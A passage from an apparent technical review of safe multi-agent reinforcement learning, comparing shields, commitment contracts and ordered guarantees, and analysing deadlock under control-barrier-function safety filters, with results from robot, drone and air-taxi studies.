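In Car Platoon, the algorithm certified fewer than one candidate in 500. In Pressure Plate, it certified only one contract, so the bandit had nothing to choose from. The results there show the value of the commitment but don't test the selection method. In RWARE, a simulated warehouse, none of the certified contracts went beyond the safety rule. That rule already gives each robot one duty, and relying on each other's duties was enough.

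Under the default rules of Connector, RWARE and Pressure Plate, no workable shield can account for every action teammates might take. In Connector, for instance, an agent can't keep its reserved route clear by itself because it can't force a teammate off it. In RWARE, a robot carrying a shelf and the robot blocking it may have to make matching moves in the same step.

On the benchmarks where ordinary local shields work, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields, and approached the rewards of a centrally controlled team under a shield. The agents learned independently, using either PPO or a neural version of Q-learning. This is good evidence that contracts recover some of the return that local shields lose, but the paper reports the rewards only as smoothed curves. The estimates are also uncertain because they come from three runs, and a standard 95% confidence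 interval for the mean of three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side.

The centrally controlled team used one network to choose all the actions, so it differed from the contract agents in its learning algorithm as well as its shield. The remaining gap between them therefore does not measure coordination overhead. Measuring *L* − *L*꜀ would require running the same independent learners under a centralized shield.

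Contracts did not slow training. In Car Platoon, an independent PPO run took 0.73 hours with contracts and 0.77 hours with ordinary shields. These figures exclude the time needed to build the library.

### Why more permitted actions can mean less reward

Adalat and colleagues measure how permissive a contract is by the share of an agent's available actions that stay on its list. They argue that a designer should not maximize this share. A long list can contain many useless actions and leave out the one that the team needs.

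Level-Based Foraging provides a clear example. Two agents have to collect an item of food that neither can lift alone. Each has six actions: do nothing, move in one of four directions, or load. Loading succeeds only if both agents load in the same step, and the safety rule forbids failed attempts. When both stand next to the food, the safe joint actions are the 25 in which neither loads and the one in which both do. A product set can't include them all:

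| Product set | Joint actions | Share of each agent's actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent may load | 25 | 5/6 | The agents can't collect the food |
| Both agents must load | 1 | 1/6 | The agents collect the food at once |

The larger set contains 25 times as many joint actions but excludes the only one that earns a reward. An algorithm that chooses the largest set would leave the agents beside the food forever, unless they were obliged to load together, which would rule out that set.

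A shorter list can also make learning easier, as other restrictions sometimes do. The bandit accounts for both effects because it compares contracts by the returns the agents earn.

The average number of permitted joint actions, which Melcer and colleagues reported for their local shields, is therefore a poor measure of coordination overhead.

### What each remedy demands

| | Merging shields | Ordered guarantees | Contracts |
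|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Group members' states and chosen actions, at every step | None during operation | None within an episode; the agents agree on a contract between training blocks |
| Computation | During operation; grows exponentially with the size of a group | Before training; one small shield per agent or type of agent | Before training; every candidate requires a check of the joint state space |
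| Assumptions | An accurate model, a long enough lookahead and groups that form in time | Suitable guarantees from the designer, and agents that don't rely on each other in a circle | A suitable contract in the library, and enough information for each agent to work out its list |
| Largest team tested | 12 agents | 10 agents | 3 agents |

Merging shields works well for robots that have a fast, reliable radio link and only occasionally meet in small groups. This approach comes closest to removing the overhead, because a merged shield can permit a set of joint actions that isn't a product set.

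Ordered guarantees suit large teams in which influence runs mainly in one direction, as in a line of vehicles. Of the three remedies, only ordered guarantees require neither communication during operation nor large computations.

Contracts let agents rely on each other in both directions, but they don't solve the scaling problem. Checking a contract covers the whole joint state space, as a centralized shield does, and also tracks every agent's obligation. If each obligation needs a two-state automaton, ten agents multiply the number of states by up to 1,024. The algorithm may have to repeat this check for thousands of candidates.

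Commitments also make agents depend on one another's shields. A strict local shield keeps the Pressure Plate runner safe even if a holder's shield fails, by never letting the runner through a door. Under the contract, the runner can reach the goal, but a holder can trap it by leaving a plate too early.

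## Deadlock under safety filters in continuous control

Shields, ordered guarantees and contracts all restrict which actions an agent may take from a finite list. A robot that chooses a velocity has infinitely many actions, so designers usually give it a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe velocity with a nearby safe one. Even if the filter makes the smallest possible correction at every moment, it can bring a team of robots to a permanent standstill.

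### A speed limit that tightens with distance

Many of these filters use a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the robots' positions that is zero or positive as long as they are safely apart. For two robots, *h* can be the distance between them minus the required distance *D*. The filter enforces

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. If α is 1 per second, two robots with 3 m to spare may approach each other at up to 3 m/s, and two with 0.5 m to spare at only 0.5 m/s. At *h* = 0 they may not come any closer, so *h* never becomes negative.

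Many velocities meet this condition, and the filter selects those with the smallest sum of squared differences from the desired velocities. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) uses such a filter to modify an existing controller as little as possible in a team of agile and cumbersome robots. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a robot testbed that filters remote users' commands more than 30 times a second. In one experiment, ten robots swapped positions under its filter. The barrier functions that Xiao and colleagues compared with merging shields belong to the same family.

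The condition is slightly stricter than safety requires. Robots that can stop instantly could drive at full speed until *h* reaches 0, but the filter slows them earlier. The fastest permitted behaviour, *B*, can therefore take a little longer than the fastest safe one, *S*. A larger α reduces this difference.

### Two robots on a line

Suppose robot 1 is on the left with a desired velocity of *v*₁ = +1 m/s, and robot 2 is on the right with a desired velocity of *v*₂ = −1 m/s, where positive is rightward. At these velocities the gap shrinks at *v*₁ − *v*₂ = 2 m/s, and the filter changes nothing as long as α*h* is at least 2.

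Once α*h* is below 2, the filter has to reduce the closing speed by 2 − α*h*. It can slow either robot or both. The sum of the squared corrections is smallest when the robots share the reduction equally, so the filtered velocities are

*v*₁ = +α*h*/2 and *v*₂ = −α*h*/2.

The gap then follows d*h*/d*t* = −α*h*, which means that *h* shrinks exponentially. With α = 1, the filter starts to act at *h* = 2 m, and from then on *h* = 2e⁻ᵗ:

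| Seconds since the filter began to act | Distance to spare, *h* | Speed of each robot | Correction to each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 m | 1.000 m/s | 0.000 m/s |
| 1 | 0.736 m | 0.368 m/s | 0.632 m/s |
| 2 | 0.271 m | 0.135 m/s | 0.865 m/s |
| 4 | 0.037 m | 0.018 m/s | 0.982 m/s |

The robots never quite stop, but neither passes the other. Each travels less than one more metre, however long the run lasts. With α = 10, the filter would start to act at 0.2 m instead of 2 m, but the robots would still end up in the same positions.

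On a line, the safety requirement makes this endless delay unavoidable, because no safe policy could get the robots past each other. On an open floor, the filter permits a short detour that would get them past each other, so *B* is finite. If the robots still get stuck there, it is because their desired velocities never direct them onto the detour.

### Why a plane usually offers a way out

In a plane, the condition limits only the part of the velocity that points along the line between the two robots. Sideways motion does not bring them closer, so the filter does not change it. If the robots are slightly out of line, each desired velocity has a small sideways part, so the robots slide around each other.

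How long this takes depends on the angle θ between the robots' direction of travel and the line that joins them. Suppose the robots are already at the required distance *D* and keep wanting to move in opposite directions at 1 m/s. The filter removes the closing part of their motion and leaves a relative sideways speed of 2 sin θ, so the angle grows at the rate dθ/d*t* = (2/*D*) sin θ. Starting from θ₀, the robots are side by side, and free to go, after (*D*/2) × ln(1/tan(θ₀/2)) seconds. For *D* = 1 m:

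| Starting angle | Time until side by side |
|---|---|
| 10° | 1.2 s |
| 1° | 2.4 s |
| 0.1° | 3.5 s |
| 0° | Never |

Every tenfold improvement in alignment adds about 1.15 seconds. At exactly 0°, the desired velocities have no sideways component, and the filter does not add one because doing so would make its correction larger.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, prove that deadlock is unavoidable when two robots and their goals all lie on one line and each robot's goal is beyond the other robot. In their model, a robot's desired speed is proportional to its distance from the goal, and the safety filter gives each robot half of the responsibility for avoiding a collision. The filter at first corrects neither robot, then slows one, and later slows both. From that point both move at the same speed, which depends only on the gap between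 them and the filter's settings. Giving one robot a higher desired speed at the same distance from its goal therefore changes where the robots get stuck but doesn't prevent the deadlock.

Three identical robots at the corners of an equilateral triangle also get stuck if each has its goal on the opposite side. They move inward until every pair is at the required distance. Grover and colleagues show that in each of these standstills, the pull towards a robot's goal balances the push from the neighbours it is touching. With more robots, there are more ways to get stuck. A computer count found one possible pattern of contacts for two robots, four patterns for three robots and 18 for four robots.

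For two robots, the positions that produce a deadlock form a set of measure zero, so a position picked at random has zero probability of being one of them. Sensor noise made the necessary alignment so hard to achieve with two real robots that Grover and colleagues had to start them in a deadlock. But three real robots did deadlock on their own, and someone had to intervene. Exact symmetry therefore does not fully explain deadlock in larger groups, where a small nudge may push a robot away from one neighbour and into another.

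### Giving up the smallest correction

The squared corrections show why a minimal filter prefers a standstill. When two robots facing each other at the required distance both want to move at 1 m/s, the filter has at least three safe options:

| Response | Sum of squared corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 1² + 1² = 2 | Deadlock |
| Both stop advancing and move to their own right at 0.5 m/s | 2 × (1² + 0.5²) = 2.5 | They begin to pass |
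| Robot 1 continues and robot 2 backs away at 1 m/s | 0² + 2² = 4 | Robot 1 advances |

The filter accounts only for the present moment, so it selects the first response, although the second would save the most time. Most remedies make one of the other responses more likely.

The simplest remedy is a small random push. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) notes that the robots may fall back into deadlock afterwards, since the same filter takes over again. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) notes that such pushes often lead to inefficient routes. A right-hand rule works better. Every robot can follow the same rule, because two robots that face each other and both veer right end up on different sides. Grover and colleagues use a similar rotation. When robots have nearly stopped short of their goals, a separate controller turns them around their common centre at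 the required distance until they have swapped places. They prove that two robots then reach their goals without getting stuck again, and they tested the method on groups of two and three.

Another approach gives one robot priority. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) detects symmetry from the angle between two robots' relative position and relative velocity, and changes their speeds so that one goes first. If both are a distance *d* from a crossing point and robot 1 has length *l*, robot 1 clears the point by the time robot 2 arrives if its speed is at least (*d* + *l*)/*d* times robot 2's. For a robot half a metre long, a 10% difference is enough at a distance of 5 m, but at half a metre the first robot has to be twice as fast. Adjusting speeds early therefore requires a much smaller difference. The method still needs a way to choose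 which robot goes first. *LIVEPOINT* lists first-come, first-served rules and auctions, which are more flexible but require communication. *GameChat* (2025) describes work by Garg and colleagues in which language models choose a leader after a deadlock occurs.

Designers can also build the preference into the filter itself. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) adds a penalty that encodes which robot in a pair should yield. The filter then minimizes a weighted sum of this penalty and the distance from the desired velocities, which is intended to eliminate deadlock states. In the example above, a large enough penalty for robot 1 yielding would give the third response a lower weighted sum than the first.

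Deadlock also depends on the information available to each filter. Jankovic and Santillo (2020), in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, compared a centralized filter with filters for robots that do not communicate. Filters that adjusted only their own robot's motion were worse than the centralized filter at getting robots to their destinations without gridlock or large detours. A filter that also estimated the other robots' corrections, and revised these estimates from observed behaviour, did as well as the centralized one. In these simulations, robots that could observe one another could therefore avoid much of the loss from decentralization without communicating.

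### When no velocity satisfies every neighbour

In the model of Grover and colleagues, a robot can always meet all its conditions by stopping, because every neighbour takes its share of responsibility. This no longer holds if neighbours keep approaching or if vehicles cannot stop.

Suppose three neighbours surround a robot at equal angles of 120°, and each approaches at 1 m/s. With α = 1 and 0.5 m to spare in each direction, the gap to each neighbour may shrink at no more than 0.5 m/s, so the robot has to retreat from each one at 0.5 m/s or more. It can do this for any two of them by heading towards the third at 1 m/s, but no velocity works for all three. If **n**₁, **n**₂ and **n**₃ are unit vectors pointing at the neighbours, the robot's velocity **v** must satisfy **n**ᵢ · **v** ≤ −0.5 for each neighbour. The unit vectors sum to zero, so adding the three conditions gives 0 ≤ −1.5, which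 is impossible.

A state can be safe for every pair of robots, meaning that each pair alone could avoid a collision, but unsafe for the whole group. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, call such states "leaky corners". They simulate air taxis that must fly at 30 m/s or more and can turn only slowly. Under a pairwise filter, two taxis on a dangerous course pass each other safely. When a third joins them, two come closer than the safety distance, although all three try to avoid it and every pair started in a state safe for that pair.

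Computing the exact safe states for the whole group would avoid this, but as with centralized shields, the computation quickly becomes impractical as the number of vehicles grows.

### Avoiding crowds and filtering the rest

Choi and colleagues instead train agents to stay out of crowded encounters. Their method has three layers:

1. **A learned policy** proposes an action from what the agent observes nearby. During training, the agent pays a penalty when more than one other agent is within a "conflict range" and getting closer.
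2. **A prioritization step** picks the neighbour with the lowest barrier value, meaning the pair in the most urgent danger.
3. **A pairwise filter** changes the actions of the two agents as little as possible. Both agents solve the same small optimization problem, so their corrections fit together without negotiation.

The barrier function is computed in advance. For every relative position and motion of two vehicles, it gives the closest distance they would reach if both did their best to stay apart. Computing it for the air taxis took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

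A second calculation sets the conflict range by assuming that the other vehicle behaves as badly as possible. Beyond this range, an agent can avoid a collision whatever the other vehicle does. If at most one neighbour is within the range, and that pair is still safe, the agent and its neighbours can keep the agent safe from all of them. This is why a single close neighbour incurs no penalty. The proof covers only one agent's own encounters, so its neighbours may still come into conflict with one another.

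Choi and colleagues compared the method with two others in simulated drone flights: DG-PPO, which learns its own barrier function, and a filter with a hand-designed barrier function. All methods trained with four drones. In a test with four drones, all did well. With eight drones changing places between two lines, the results over 25 episodes differed:

| Method | Goals reached | Near collisions |
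|---|---|---|
| DG-PPO | 100% | 9.1% |
| Hand-designed barrier function | 93% | 8.8% |
| Layered safety | 100% | 0% |

The near-collision rate is the share of recorded moments when drones were closer together than the safety distance. The comparison somewhat favours layered safety because DG-PPO has to learn without a model of the drones' motion.

The air taxi tests used routes around San Francisco Bay at estimated peak demand. In one, eight taxis merged into a single corridor. In the other, 16 taxis flew through two crossing corridors. The table shows averages over 25 episodes:

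| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: near collisions | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: near collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 987.4 s | 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 780.5 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and crowding penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 660.8 s | 0.056% |

The full method cut travel time by a third in both tests. Avoiding crowds saved time because taxis that missed a waypoint had to circle back to it. Near collisions still occurred, and in the crossing test they were about as common as without any safety training. In that test, the filter without the penalty shortened flights but more than doubled near collisions.

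Choi and colleagues also flew three real drones through two shared waypoints to separate landing spots. The drones finished in 12.95 seconds with the full method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without a filter but flown with one. Most of the difference arose because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were passing, so it had to come round again. In a simulation of the same course, the average times were 16.91 and 19.08 seconds, so the full method took 11% less time.

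### Training with the filter or adding it afterwards

The second drone policy had never been run with the safety filter before the flight. A designer who trains agents first and adds the filter later deliberately creates the same situation. Agents that have learned to fly straight at their goals may then get stuck where the filter stops them. If the filter is on during training, a blocked agent makes no progress and receives less reward, which gives it an incentive to learn a detour.

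To test the benefit, Choi and colleagues trained drones in several ways and then flew them all under the filter. The table shows mean travel times over 100 episodes in three settings: four drones with random waypoints, six in a shared corridor, and three on the course from the hardware test.

| Training | Random | Corridor | Hardware course |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 18.33 s | 29.18 s | 19.08 s |
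| No filter, crowding penalty | 17.73 s | 28.59 s | 18.44 s |
| Filter from the start, no penalty | 18.73 s | 29.11 s | 18.79 s |
| Filter phased in, no penalty | 17.56 s | 28.46 s | 16.09 s |
| Filter phased in, penalty for corrections | 20.52 s | 31.25 s | 18.36 s |
| Filter phased in, crowding penalty | 17.81 s | 28.59 s | 16.91 s |

Using the filter from the start of training made almost no difference. Phasing it in helped, most clearly on the hardware course. Agents trained without a filter for the first half, and then the required distance grew gradually from zero. Choi and colleagues explain that an early filter limits exploration and makes agents too cautious. Drones trained with a penalty for corrections had the slowest flights in two settings, even though they met in crowds least often. They had probably learned to avoid encounters that the filter would have handled safely.

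The paper states that training with the filter was better on every measure, but the travel times don't fully support this. With the crowding penalty, drones trained without the filter were slightly faster on random waypoints and equally fast in the corridor. The full method was also slower than the phased-in filter alone in all three settings, though its drones reached more waypoints in the first two. Since all the drones flew with the same filter during testing, these differences reflect how well they learned to work with it. The tests included no centralized filter as a baseline, so they don't measure the remaining coordination overhead.

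Choi and colleagues report final results rather than learning curves. For those, the evidence comes from single agents. *Safety Filtering While Training* trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight with PPO, using a filter that looks ahead to check that a safe path remains. Its full method also penalized corrections and started every episode from a safe state. Five training runs per method gave these average returns, out of a maximum of 250:

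| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter on, moderate penalty for corrections | 214.1 | 31.2 |

The first policy lost 22 points when the filter was added after training. Training with the filter recovered 14 of those points, but training without it and with a well-chosen penalty for violations recovered 10. On a real drone, the gain from training with the filter was 20% over training with neither filter nor penalty, and only about 1% over training with a penalty.

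The learning curves show a larger benefit, with the full method reaching 80% of its final return ten times faster than standard training and passing a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. However, each step took five times as long to compute, so reaching 200 took about twice as much computing time. The extra computation is worthwhile when each step is slow or risky, as on a real drone. Part of the gain came from the safe starting states, which sped up learning considerably.

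Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, likewise found faster convergence with a barrier-function filter. A simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and both variants that trained with the filter learned faster than the two that didn't. The final test used 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
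| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The study shows the effect of removing the filter after training, but not of adding one. An agent trained with only the filter came to depend on it, and without it did worse than an agent that never had one. Adding a safety reward, which penalizes proposed actions that the filter would correct, largely prevented this.

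Oh and colleagues prove that filtering preserves the best safe return when the filter is active throughout training, so their proof doesn't support adding the filter later. The agent must train under the filter's effects but doesn't need to be given information about the filter. *FAITH* (2026) trains its task policy in this way, with no safety penalty. Its filter is learned and only approximates a perfect one, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the finished controller.

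Neither single-agent experiment includes moving neighbours that learn alongside the agent. Yang and colleagues' filter also handles only one condition at a time, for the nearest obstacle or wall. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) attributes this limit to the computation needed to solve an optimization problem at every training step, and presents a faster method that makes training with several conditions practical. Faster computation helps an agent find a velocity that satisfies the conditions for all its neighbours, but only if one exists.
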